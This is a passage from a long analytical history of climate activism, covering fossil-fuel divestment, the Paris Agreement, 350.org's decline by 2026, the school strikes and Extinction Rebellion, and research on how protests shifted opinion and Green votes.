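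When a university sells a share, somebody else buys it, and the company loses no money. Divestment can hurt the company only by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing it. If enough people refuse to own oil shares, the remaining investors must hold more than they would like and will pay less for them.

The finance economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later calculated how much divestment could change a company's cost of capital. The effect depends on how much of the world's invested money divests, how large the targeted companies are, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. Shares that move with the market are easy to replace with others, so even a small discount attracts buyers. Using data on American ethical investing in general, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated a change of less than a hundredth of a percentage point,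 far too little to make a company cancel a project.

Their model covers shares, but loans may work differently. Coal companies rely heavily on a small number of banks. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted policies against lending to coal, companies that depended on them borrowed less and were more likely to close power plants. Divestment campaigners can claim some credit if they helped make coal disreputable among bankers, but the banks had other reasons to leave, including cheap gas and falling demand. Shell told investors in its 2018 annual report that divestment could harm its share price and its access to capital. Campaigners often quote this, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can identify.

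### What divestment did to the debate

Schifeling and Hoffman looked for the campaign's effect in newspapers. They collected about 42,000 articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and used software to map which people and issues appeared together. In a network like this, an issue is central if it often appears alongside other issues that are central themselves:

centrality of an issue ∝ sum over other issues of (times they appear together × the other issue's centrality)

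At first, McKibben, 350.org and divestment were on the edge of the network, while conservative positions, mostly denial, and liberal ones, such as a carbon tax, were moderately central. From late 2012 into 2013, divestment and the liberal issues both became much more central. Their centrality fell for a few quarters from late 2014 but stayed above its earlier level. Hoffman says in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists were writing about policies such as cap-and-trade before McKibben's ideas reached the news.

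Next to a campaign to abolish the fossil-fuel industry, a carbon tax looked moderate, which Schifeling and Hoffman call a positive radical flank effect. The divestment campaign also gave rise to a version of its argument that financiers could use. Business papers began discussing "stranded assets", reserves that lose their value because nobody can burn them, and in September 2015 Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers about such assets. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything* (2014), which blamed capitalism, had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that bankers could not translate her argument into their own terms.

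The study shows that these ideas rose together, but its evidence on why is weaker. It had no comparison group, and Hurricane Sandy and a presidential election both took place in late 2012. The starting date also exaggerates the change. In 2011 carbon pricing was out of the news because the Senate had just dropped it, so part of the later rise may be a recovery. McKibben probably did more to publicise the financial argument than to originate it. Carbon Tracker, a London research group, had published a report on "unburnable carbon" in 2011, before the campaign began, and he took his reserve figure from it.

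An issue can also be central in the news without being popular, since it scores just as highly when its opponents attack it. Roberts adds that the result may not apply in other countries, where few large parties reject climate policy altogether, and that the data end before Trump's election. The study is still better evidence than most that a campaign can miss its stated target and help moderate allies, though it cannot show that the newspaper coverage led to any law.

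### The People's Climate March

On 21 September 2014, two days before world leaders met at the UN in New York to discuss climate change, 350.org and about 1,500 other organisations held the People's Climate March in the city. Organisers first estimated the crowd at 311,000 and later at 400,000. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, joined the march. Trade unions and community groups from heavily polluted neighbourhoods marched near the front, which gave the movement some of the breadth that Skocpol had found missing in 2010.

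The organisers avoided a specific policy demand to keep so many groups together. Critics on the left complained that politicians could applaud the march without agreeing to anything. Obama mentioned the marchers in his UN speech, and in November he and Xi Jinping announced emissions targets for the United States and China, after negotiations between their officials that had begun months before the march. The march may have made a deal more attractive at home for Obama, but it can't explain why China wanted one.

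### How the Paris Agreement works

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. They agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Kyoto had negotiated a limit for each rich country. Under Paris every country, rich or poor, writes its own pledge, and the agreement sets the procedure:

national pledge → reports on progress → collective review → stronger pledge

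Countries submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. They must report their emissions in a common format, using counting methods like those the IPCC developed in the 1990s. A "global stocktake", first completed in 2023 and repeated every five years, compares countries' combined efforts with the temperature goals. Each country has a legal duty to make a pledge and pursue policies towards it, but no duty to achieve it. The committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

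This design dealt with both objections in the Senate's 95–0 resolution of 1997, since developing countries had to take part and nobody could impose a limit on the United States. American officials also insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the final draft's clause on economy-wide targets for rich countries, so that Obama could join without the Senate's approval. But a later president could then leave just as easily, and Trump has withdrawn twice.

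The first pledges fell well short. UNEP estimated in 2015 that they would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100 even if countries kept them. By 2025 its estimate, again assuming countries kept their pledges, was 2.3 to 2.5°C. The repeated pledges may have helped, but solar power and batteries also became much cheaper, and UNEP changed some of its methods. Copernicus, the EU's climate service, found that 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period above 1.5°C, and the long-term average will probably pass that level by the end of 2030, according to Common Dreams' *Fossil fuel phaseout urgent as 1.5°C target likely to be passed* (2026).

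### Who won what at Paris

Diplomats designed the structure of the Paris Agreement. The idea of letting countries choose their own pledges came from the Copenhagen Accord, and governments agreed in Durban in 2011 that the next treaty would apply to all countries. The American agreement with China then made it much harder for other countries to refuse. None of these steps required protest marches, and the process closely resembled the insider bargaining of earlier years.

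The 1.5°C goal came mainly from small island states, which could lose much of their land to rising seas. Their alliance demanded it before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, along with a greenhouse gas concentration below 350 parts per million. They failed to get the goal into the accord but secured a promise to consider it later. A formal review followed, and in 2015 its experts reported that 2°C was not a safe limit. At Paris, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought the islands, the European Union, the United States and dozens of poorer countries into a "High Ambition Coalition" that backed mentioning 1.5°C. The islands had to make a concession in return, as rich countries accepted an article on climate damage only with a separate statement that it provided no basis for liability or compensation.

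The marchers' contribution is the hardest to find in the text of the Paris Agreement. Activists had chanted the small island states' slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", since Copenhagen, and 350.org had spent years publicising a limit stricter than the official one. This made the islands' demand better known and gave politicians some credit at home for supporting it. But crowds could apply little pressure in Paris, where the government had banned marches after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and the islands had also been making their case through official channels throughout. Campaigners probably helped more with the 1.5°C goal than with the system of pledges, in which they had little say. The conference asked the IPCC to report on 1.5°C, and the school strikers later took their deadline from that report, published in 2018.

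### The reaction

State legislators responded to the pipeline protests with new criminal and civil penalties. In 2017, a year after large protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, Oklahoma made trespassing at pipelines and other "critical infrastructure" a separate crime. Anyone who damages a site can go to prison for up to ten years, and an organisation that conspires with trespassers can face ten times the fine. Industry groups promoted similar bills, and many states passed them. In 2019 South Dakota, expecting protests against Keystone XL, passed a law that let the state sue people who encouraged a riot even if they were not there. A federal judge blocked parts of that law, and the state agreed not to enforce them.

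In 2012 a large construction workers' union left an alliance of unions and environmental groups over Keystone XL. In 2021 Texas responded to divestment by barring many state funds from investing with financial companies that "boycott" the oil and gas industry, and other Republican states copied it.

On 3 December 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which restricts the power that campaigners had persuaded Obama and Biden to use. The Senate had passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. IANS's *Trump says Keystone XL pipeline will be completed* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials could no longer revoke a project's approval. Common Dreams' *'We'll Get It Done,' Trump Says of Keystone XL Pipeline* (2026) notes that the original project has not formally restarted. Democrats also had reason to want the rule, because Trump had been cancelling permits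 for wind farms, and Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) explains that the bill protected every kind of energy project. Presidents of both parties had used the same power against projects they disliked, so wind developers may benefit from the law as much as pipeline companies.

### 350.org in 2026

350.org is now smaller and short of money. It suspended its American programmes in November 2025 and kept only three posts there (Colman, 2025, *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*). Its director, Anne Jellema, told partner organisations that income had dropped by 25% for its 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to the Politico report quoted in *350.org activities largely suspended in the US* (2025). The group's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $16.9 million, down from $19.7 million in 2024, and spending of $21.9 million. 350.org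 covered the difference from its reserves, and its net assets fell by about half, to $4.7 million.

350.org still had 164 permanent staff in 29 countries and 407 local groups. Many American groups that use the 350 name are independent of it and have carried on. The 16 largest together employed more than 70 people, according to 350 Mass (2025), which is one of them. The loose structure that made the 2009 day of action possible has helped the local groups survive the problems at 350.org itself.

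350.org has also hardened its attitude to the UN talks. In November 2026 it urged governments to reject the main text at the yearly climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, and the meeting ended without an overall agreement. Singhal (2026), writing for the organisation in *COP31*, called this outcome a win because the text did not mention fossil fuels and offered vulnerable countries no real money. But those countries still left without the money, and any better offer will need the same governments' consent.

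## School strikes and Extinction Rebellion, 2018 and 2019

The 2015 Paris conference asked the IPCC what it would take to keep warming to 1.5°C. Governments approved the summary of the resulting report in Incheon, South Korea, on 6 October 2018. Seven weeks earlier, the Swedish schoolgirl Greta Thunberg had begun a strike outside her country's parliament. At the end of October, a new British group, Extinction Rebellion, declared itself in rebellion against the British government. Campaigners soon turned one of the report's figures into a deadline.

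### "Twelve years left"

*Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1.0°C and that, at the current rate, warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. It also compared computer-model scenarios in which warming stopped at about 1.5°C with others in which it stopped below 2°C.

| | Scenarios for 1.5°C | Scenarios for below 2°C |
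|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower (40–60%) | About 25% lower (10–30%) |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide | Around 2050 (2045–2055) | Around 2070 (2065–2080) |
| Further decline of coral reefs at that temperature | 70–90% | More than 99% |

The ranges for emissions and net zero cover the middle half of the scenarios.

The report also estimated how much more carbon dioxide people could emit in total. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget was about 420 billion tonnes from the start of 2018, and the world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget would last ten years. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, it would last twice as long:

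years to net zero = 2 × remaining budget ÷ yearly emissions = 2 × 420 ÷ 42 = 20

That puts net zero at about 2038. For an even chance, the budget was 580 billion tonnes, which puts net zero at about 2045. The scenarios can reach net zero later partly because they also remove carbon dioxide from the air. The budgets were uncertain by several hundred billion tonnes, so these dates are approximate.

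"Twelve years" came from subtracting 2018, the year the report came out, from 2030, a year for which it gave a figure. On the day of its release, The Guardian (2018) reported that there was "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C, and Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found similar countdowns elsewhere, including one of "barely 10 years". In January 2019 Greta Thunberg, the striking schoolgirl, wrote that the world was less than 12 years from being unable to undo its mistakes, according to a handout from Kendrick School in England. Her call for emissions to fall by at least half in that time was close to the report's figure, but the report did not describe 2030 as a point of no return.

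Several climate scientists objected to the twelve-year slogan. In Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), Kate Marvel of NASA compared climate change to a slope that people slide down, not a cliff they fall off. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's authors, argued that the slogan was wrong if it meant that chaos would begin in 2030. His best estimate was that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040. It could do so by 2030 if the planet had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by 0.25°C per decade, but he wrote that most of the striking teenagers would not experience another quarter of a degree as Armageddon. If the slogan meant that governments had twelve years in which to act, he thought it understated the urgency, because emissions had to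 start falling at once to halve by 2030.

Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA, made a similar point in InsideClimate News' *What Does ‘12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)*. He found the 2030 target useful for showing how much the next decade mattered, but thought some part of the climate system might already be past a tipping point. Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* is more sympathetic to the campaigners, arguing that missing the 2030 target would make every later step harder even if no sudden collapse followed.

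The slogan was as easy to remember as Toronto's 20% target or 350.org's number, and more urgent than either. It was also riskier, because its deadline would pass. Allen worried about what the strikers would think in 2030 if the world was much the same. The fear the slogan caused also disturbed him, and he mentioned a colleague's 11-year-old who had come home in tears. In a lecture for Gresham College (2023), he described abuse from people who thought he was refusing to admit that it was already too late.

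### How one strike became thousands

In May 2018 Thunberg, then 15, was one of the winners of an environmental writing competition in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. In *I’m Too Young to Do This* (2019), she recalls that several people contacted her after the paper published her article, including Bo Thorén of Fossil Free Dalsland, a local campaign group. He was discussing possible protests with other activists. Thunberg liked the idea of a school strike, which came from American pupils who had walked out of class over gun laws after the Parkland shooting in Florida, but she could not persuade anyone in the group to join her, according to EBSCO's *Greta Thunberg*.

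Greta Thunberg sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, three weeks before a general election. She had a hand-painted sign and factsheets for passers-by, according to Right Livelihood, a Swedish foundation that later gave her an award. The World Today's *Pigtailed climate warrior* (2019) notes that Sweden had just had a very hot summer with large forest fires. The country already had a climate law, passed in 2017, which nordics.info's *Greta Thunberg* calls relatively clear and ambitious. Thunberg did not think the law went far enough, and after the election she continued her strike on Fridays.

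Greta Thunberg's school strike spread slowly at first. On 2 November 2018 people joined it in 19 places in Sweden. In December she spoke at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, and the speech made her famous. Pupils in other countries were soon striking too, under the name Fridays for Future.

A school strike is easy to organise. It needs no membership list, permit or coach to the capital, and pupils can hold it outside the nearest town hall. Izzy Warren, a 15-year-old striker in London, explained in The Ecologist's *The rise of a new climate activism* that young people cannot travel much, so the organisers wanted events everywhere. Children skipping school also attracted more notice than adults skipping work would have, because people argued about whether children should miss lessons to protest, and every argument gave the strikers more publicity. Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate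 movement drives public debate about policy* reports that in Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel welcomed the protests and members of her own party complained that she was encouraging truancy.

Much of the recruiting also happened through schools. For *Protest for a future*, Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues surveyed participants in the strikes of 15 March 2019 in 13 European cities. They approached more than 10,000 people, chosen systematically to cover the whole crowd, and 1,905 answered an online questionnaire.

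- About 72% of the school pupils had asked somebody else to come. Most of these had asked a friend, and 65% had asked a schoolmate.
- For 38% of the pupils it was their first demonstration. In earlier surveys of other protests, about 10% of participants were new.
- Only about 10% of the pupils belonged or gave money to an environmental organisation, compared with 35% of the adults.
- About 45% of the pupils said Thunberg had affected their decision to join.

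Most of these young people had therefore not come from established environmental groups. About two-thirds of the pupils were female, and 71% had at least one parent with a university degree, so they were not representative of their generation. The survey probably missed some of the youngest strikers, because they were less likely to fill in the questionnaire. In Stockholm, 76% of those who gave only a short street interview were under 20, compared with 54% of those who completed the questionnaire.

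### Counting the strikers

The usual figure for the March strike is 1.6 million people worldwide. Nordics.info gives 1.8 million for the March and May strikes together, which would leave only 200,000 for May, so the two figures probably come from different counting methods. For the week of 20 to 27 September, organisers claimed 7.6 million people at more than 6,000 events in 185 countries.

These totals are mostly sums of local organisers' reports, and there seems to be no independent worldwide count. The closest alternative is researchers' estimates for the cities they surveyed. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, reports a September repeat of the March survey, and seven cities appear in both.

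| City | March 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |

Turnout did grow in six of the seven, and by a great deal in Berlin and Stockholm. But the highest estimate for Berlin is nearly three times the lowest. If the lowest is right, and organisers everywhere exaggerated in the same proportion, the worldwide total would be about 2.8 million, still far more than attended the Copenhagen demonstration or the People's Climate March.

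The protests grew partly because in September the organisers explicitly asked adults to join as well. People aged 19 or under made up only about a third of the crowds. Turnout varied enormously from place to place. The researchers estimated 250,000 people in New York, where Thunberg led the march, and counted 136 at the event they surveyed in Oslo.

### Extinction Rebellion's plan

Extinction Rebellion began as a campaign of Rising Up!, a small British group whose earlier protests had mostly failed to attract attention. In December 2017 one of its members, Roger Hallam, wrote a strategy paper called "Pivoting to the Real Issue". Carvalho and Gardner, in *Extinction Rebellion*, describe the paper and what the group did with it. Gail Bradbrook, another founder, thought the plan needed more preparation, but the group went ahead. The strategy that developed from the paper had five steps:

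1. Tell people plainly how bad things could get. Hallam accepted that most would switch off, but expected 1 to 5% to be frightened enough to act.
2. Recruit them face to face. The group held about 60 talks, called "Heading for Extinction", between March and October 2018.
3. Ask them to break the law without violence and, if necessary, to go to prison.
4. Block roads in the capital for days at a time. The Climate Camps had targeted particular polluters, whereas Extinction Rebellion aimed at the government.
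5. Accept mass arrest. The police must then either leave the roads blocked or carry away hundreds of peaceful people in front of the cameras, and both give the campaign publicity.

Extinction Rebellion aimed to force the government to meet three demands. The government should "tell the truth" about the climate emergency, cut emissions to net zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly to lead decisions on climate policy. The assembly would be made up of residents chosen by lot, who would hear evidence and make recommendations. Extinction Rebellion rejected ordinary electoral politics, yet it relied on an elected government to carry out all three demands.

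The talks initially attracted few people beyond existing activists. The *Guardian* columnist George Monbiot wrote about the campaign in October, and the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article. About 1,000 people came to Parliament Square on 31 October to hear the declaration of rebellion, and police arrested 15.

In April 2019 thousands of Extinction Rebellion supporters occupied several sites in central London, including bridges, for up to two weeks. They used a boat to block one of the main shopping junctions. Police arrested more than 1,100 people, and supporters held protests in at least 34 other countries. Nearly three-quarters of the London participants had been to ten demonstrations or fewer, so the protests reached people outside the usual circle of activists. Hallam wanted the protests to be fun as well as disruptive because he thought most people respond better to a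 celebration than to a solemn political event.

The two movements became prominent in different countries. Smith and Bognar (2019), in *A Window for Climate Action*, counted articles in leading newspapers from August 2018 to October 2019. In Germany, about 15 times as many articles mentioned Fridays for Future as Extinction Rebellion. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion got more coverage, but much of it was negative or questioned the group's tactics. Neither movement got much coverage in American newspapers.

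### Where the 3.5% rule comes from

Extinction Rebellion believed it could win with a small minority of the public. It based this on research by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that none of the campaigns had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak. Activists read this as a rule, which in Britain would mean about 2.3 million people.

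The campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or break away from a state. Under a dictatorship, anyone who joins a protest risks prison or death, so a large crowd implies that many more people agree but are staying at home. Soldiers and officials then begin to doubt that the ruler will last, and may stop obeying orders. A British protester usually risks only a fine, and a prime minister who ignores 2.3 million protesters still has the police, the civil service and possibly most of the voters. The goal is also different, since a dictator has to resign only once, while a government that gives in on climate must replace boilers, cars and power stations for decades, and the next government can stop the work.

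The evidence for the figure is weak even for dictatorships. Very few campaigns ever became that large, and people may be more willing to join when a regime is already collapsing, so the regime's weakness may partly explain the size of the crowd. In 2020 Chenoweth published a list of cautions, noting that most successful campaigns had never reached the threshold and that more data had revealed two that passed it and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Carvalho and Gardner cite critics who object both to applying the figure to democracies and to treating social change as if it followed laws like those of natural science.

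Organisers in New Zealand claimed 170,000 strikers on 27 September 2019, almost exactly 3.5% of the population. Parliament passed a climate law that November, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so the law is weak evidence that reaching 3.5% changes policy in a democracy. Supporters of the 3.5% rule could answer that it requires sustained participation, and the strike lasted one day.

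Martin Luther King's campaigns, which Extinction Rebellion also cited, were a better precedent. King used mass arrest in a country with elections and won federal laws. But he confronted local officials whose violence shocked voters elsewhere, and the laws he wanted required little of most of those voters. Cutting emissions to net zero in six years would have affected how almost everyone in Britain travelled and heated their homes.

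### Sunrise and the Democratic Party

The Sunrise Movement, founded in 2017, was the main American group in this wave. Two of its founders, Varshini Prakash and Sara Blazevic, had run student divestment campaigns. They concluded from the Republican Party's record that bipartisan bargaining was hopeless and set out to change the Democrats instead.

On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House of Representatives, about 200 Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's leader there. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat, joined them. Police arrested 51 people, and the sit-in made national news. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal, a non-binding resolution for a ten-year programme of public investment in clean energy. It cited the IPCC's range of 40 to 60% for emissions cuts by 2030 and also called for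 guaranteed jobs, health care and housing.

Like Extinction Rebellion, Sunrise used sit-ins, but it also endorsed candidates and threatened unhelpful Democrats with primary challengers. This gave it the kind of power over politicians that the Tea Party had used against moderate Republicans and that USCAP's company heads had lacked. It also tied climate policy more closely to one party. When the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, forced a vote on the resolution in March, 57 senators voted against it and none voted for it. Most Democrats voted "present" to avoid taking a side.

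### Why it happened then

Thunberg began her strike before the IPCC report came out, and Rising Up! had been touring Britain with its talk since March, so the report cannot have started the protests. It more plausibly explains why they grew so quickly afterwards. Governments had chosen the 1.5°C goal at Paris, and now their own panel had told them what it required. Campaigners could hold a government to a target it had accepted and cite a summary it had approved line by line.

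Economic conditions were also favourable. By 2018 unemployment in the rich countries of the OECD had fallen to 5.3%, from 8.3% in 2010. Smith and Bognar note that a weak economy tends to hold back environmental policy, and they give the recovery as one reason to hope that governments would now act. Participants interviewed by The Ecologist mostly credited the form of the protests, which gave ordinary people something to do. One Extinction Rebellion member contrasted this with Greenpeace, whose actions need money and highly skilled activists. The historian Alice Bell was less sure that anything unusual was happening, and pointed out that public attention to climate change had surged about once a decade since the 1980s. The previous surge, around 2006, included concerts, television series and campaign groups.

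These explanations are compatible, and the record does not show which mattered most. But a hot summer and a healthy economy do not explain why people protested by striking on Fridays. The organisers had found two kinds of protest that strangers could copy, and the report gave them a reason to start immediately.

### Listening to the science

These groups drew on expert work in almost everything they said. Thunberg repeatedly told politicians to listen to the scientists, and when the US Congress invited her to testify in September 2019, she submitted the 1.5°C report in place of a prepared statement. Carvalho and Gardner cite a count that found almost 900 links in Extinction Rebellion's material to pages about climate change and biodiversity loss. In the March survey, about 79% of participants agreed that governments must act on what climate scientists say even if most people are opposed.

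Kesgin (2022), in *Başlangıcından Günümüze İklim Hareketi*, a Turkish history of the climate movement, argues that the movement developed under the patronage of scientists from the 1980s and largely remained there. The strikers could say "listen to the science" without explaining or defending it only because thirty years of assessments had come first. James Hansen was arguing in 1988 that warming had begun, but by 2018 nearly every government agreed, so the protesters could go straight to asking why emissions were still rising.

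The movements' demands went further than the panel's report. The University of Queensland's *UN climate change panel calls for rapid, far-reaching changes* (2018) quotes the panel as calling for "unprecedented changes in all aspects of society", and Thunberg often repeated the phrase. But the panel described what different scenarios involved and left the choice to governments. It noted that its four illustrative scenarios did not indicate requirements. Extinction Rebellion's date of 2025 was 25 years earlier than the report's central date for global net zero, and Fridays for Future in Germany asked for 2035.

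Fairness and acceptable risk are both reasons to want an earlier date. The report's figure is for the whole world, and countries that grew rich on coal could fairly be expected to finish first. Its scenarios also offered only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, so anyone who wants better odds has to cut emissions faster. These are value judgements of the kind that Stephen Schneider had described to the Senate in 1988, and Allen thought the campaigners should argue for them openly. He called climate change "a festering injustice" and compared it to slavery, which abolitionists had attacked as a profitable wrong without inventing a threshold for how many slaves were tolerable.

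Appealing to science also did little to persuade people who accepted that climate change was a problem but objected to the cost of addressing it. Kesgin thinks the movement relied too exclusively on science and needed to address the social and economic circumstances of people who might join. In November 2018, while school strikes were spreading across Europe, hundreds of thousands of French drivers blocked roads to protest rising fuel taxes, which the government had defended as climate policy. The government cancelled the next increase within weeks.

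## What the protests changed in opinion, votes, law and emissions

Researchers know a fair amount about how the protests of 2018 and 2019 affected public opinion, less about votes, and very little about laws and emissions. Pollsters interview thousands of people every month, so researchers can compare answers given just before a march with those given just after it. But Britain's adoption of its net-zero target in 2019 was a single event, and researchers cannot observe whether it would have happened without the protests.

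### Concern about the climate

The best measurement comes from Germany. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a survey of about 15,000 households that runs through most of the year. They chose 17 climate protests between 2016 and 2020 that had appeared on the main public evening news. These included the global school strikes, coal-mine blockades by a group called Ende Gelände, and two Extinction Rebellion protests. The survey's schedule did not depend on the protests, so it was largely chance whether somebody gave an interview before one or after it. The basic comparison was:

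effect = share concerned in the 14 days after − share concerned in the 14 days before

In a study of 24,535 interviews, the share of people concerned about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points after adjusting for age, income, region, weather and other factors. That means about one person in 80 went from no concern to at least some. For comparison, earlier research found that unusually hot or dry weather raised environmental concern by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

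The change was mostly among people who had not been concerned before. Brehm and Gruhl found no clear rise in the share who were very concerned, who are presumably the people most likely to vote on the issue. The effect was also about 1.4 points smaller for each extra ten points of concern before a protest, and 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015. School strikes raised concern by about 1.0 point and civil disobedience by about 1.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

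British polls moved much further. The share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from 17% before Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protests to 29% just after them, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. But this is a raw comparison of two polls, and there was other climate news in the same fortnight, when the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change and Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament.

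In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) tried to separate these influences. They followed 832 adults before, during and after the April protests, and found that environmental concern rose without becoming more polarised. In an experiment with 1,441 other people, some saw a BBC report on the protests, a *Daily Mail* article or a video by Extinction Rebellion. The BBC report and the group's own video increased support for activism, while the *Mail* article reduced it. Only the group's video made people less satisfied with what the government was doing. A protest's effect on opinion therefore depends partly on news coverage, which protesters cannot control.

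Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data for this study, and Kenward was a member. He and Brick published their plan for the analysis before starting it, and the data are public, which limits how much their sympathies could have affected the results.

*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) studied the same protests with a separate survey. Afterwards people were less likely to oppose green policies and behaviour, but they were also less willing to pay extra for green products. Their views on the seriousness of environmental problems did not change. People may have absorbed Extinction Rebellion's message that governments, not shoppers, should solve the problem. It may also be easier to approve of climate policy than to pay for it, as the French government had discovered with its fuel tax.

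### When concern rises before the protest

All these before-and-after comparisons assume that nothing else changed people's minds at the same time. A study of a later German group, Last Generation, gives a reason to doubt this. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared 1,068 people interviewed near 29 of the group's protests in 2022 with people in areas that had no protest. It found no statistically significant effect on climate concern or support for the Green Party, but the study was too small to rule one out. It estimated that the protests raised strong worry about the climate by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about nine points either way.

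But concern and Green support rose a day or two before the protests and faded within about three days. People could hardly have been reacting to an announcement, because the group usually kept its plans secret from the police. The rise appeared only among people who followed the news daily. Streyczek suspects that news stories made some people more concerned and also prompted activists to protest:

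news story → more concern

news story → protest

If a news story breaks just as a protest begins, people will be more concerned afterwards even if the protest had no effect. If the story breaks a few days earlier, concern will already be high in the "before" interviews, and the comparison will understate the protest's effect. A researcher cannot tell which error occurred without knowing what the story was.

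Brehm and Gruhl's result holds up under several checks for this problem. They repeated the analysis with invented protest dates and found no effect, so the result does not just reflect a long-term rise in concern. Leaving out the days just before each protest made the estimate slightly larger. Organisers also set the dates of the global strikes well in advance, so the strikes could not have been a response to the previous day's news.

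However, organisers do choose dates close to important political events. The strike of 24 May 2019 took place two days before the European election, and the 20 September strike fell on the day the German government announced a climate package. A large demonstration to save Hambach forest from a coal mine came two days before the IPCC published its 1.5°C report. Brehm and Gruhl adjusted for federal elections and the yearly UN climate conferences, but not for these three events. Still, their estimate stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 points whichever protest they left out, so no single coincidence produced it. The protests probably raised concern a little, although some of the increase may be due to the events around them.

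A large crowd doesn't always change minds, either. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, ran two experiments during a German national election. Learning how many people had marched made participants think the movement was more effective but didn't change their environmental attitudes or voting plans. The participants were all interested in politics and may have already made up their minds. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, studied 14 movements on various issues between 2017 and 2022. Most of the major protests failed to shift opinion, according to Streyczek's summary, probably because they got too little media coverage.

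### Votes for the Greens

Most school strikers were too young to vote, so they could affect an election only through other people. To measure this effect, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, collected the dates and places of 3,906 German climate protests in 2019. They had no reliable attendance figures, so they estimated each county's participation from mobile-phone records, counting how many more journeys than usual people made from that county to places with a protest that day. They then compared participation with the change in each county's Green vote since the previous election of the same kind.

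The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more where participation was one standard deviation higher. The paper gives this as 0.5% of the party's average vote share of 15.4%, but that seems to be a mistake, since 0.76 is about 5% of 15.4.

Counties that were already becoming greener could also have produced more strikers, so Fabel and colleagues used rain on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, to isolate the strikes' effect. Rain kept some people at home, and those who missed the first strike were less likely to join later ones. It should not have affected how their neighbours voted months later in any other way. If the Greens did worse where it had rained, smaller strikes are a plausible reason.

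| Method | Extra Green vote, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties directly | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Using rain, with an adjustment for neighbouring counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Using rain, standard method | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

The range for the second estimate only just excludes zero, and the range for the third includes it. The researchers prefer the adjusted version because neighbouring counties tend to have similar weather and politics, which can make the standard method's results misleading. Even so, the evidence that the strikes caused the extra votes is weaker than it appears from the first row.

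A separate poll of 76,563 people supports a causal explanation. Where strike participation was higher, more parents said they intended to switch to the Greens, but there was no such increase among people without children at home. A general trend towards the Greens in certain counties should have affected both groups. The most likely reason is that children who had been on strike talked to their parents about it.

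When the research team released an early version, team member Maria Waldinger claimed in an ifo Institute press release (2022) that the strikes "clearly led to political 'climate change'". The final paper is more careful and describes a relationship between strikes and votes. The effect is also modest compared with the Greens' overall gains in European elections, from 10.7% of the German vote in 2014 to 20.5% in May 2019. Comparing counties cannot show how much of that rise the movement caused, because Thunberg was on television in every county, including those with few strikers.

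Valentim, a political scientist, took a different approach in *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*. He compared German areas that had a strike with areas that did not:

effect = change in Green vote with strikes − change in Green vote without strikes

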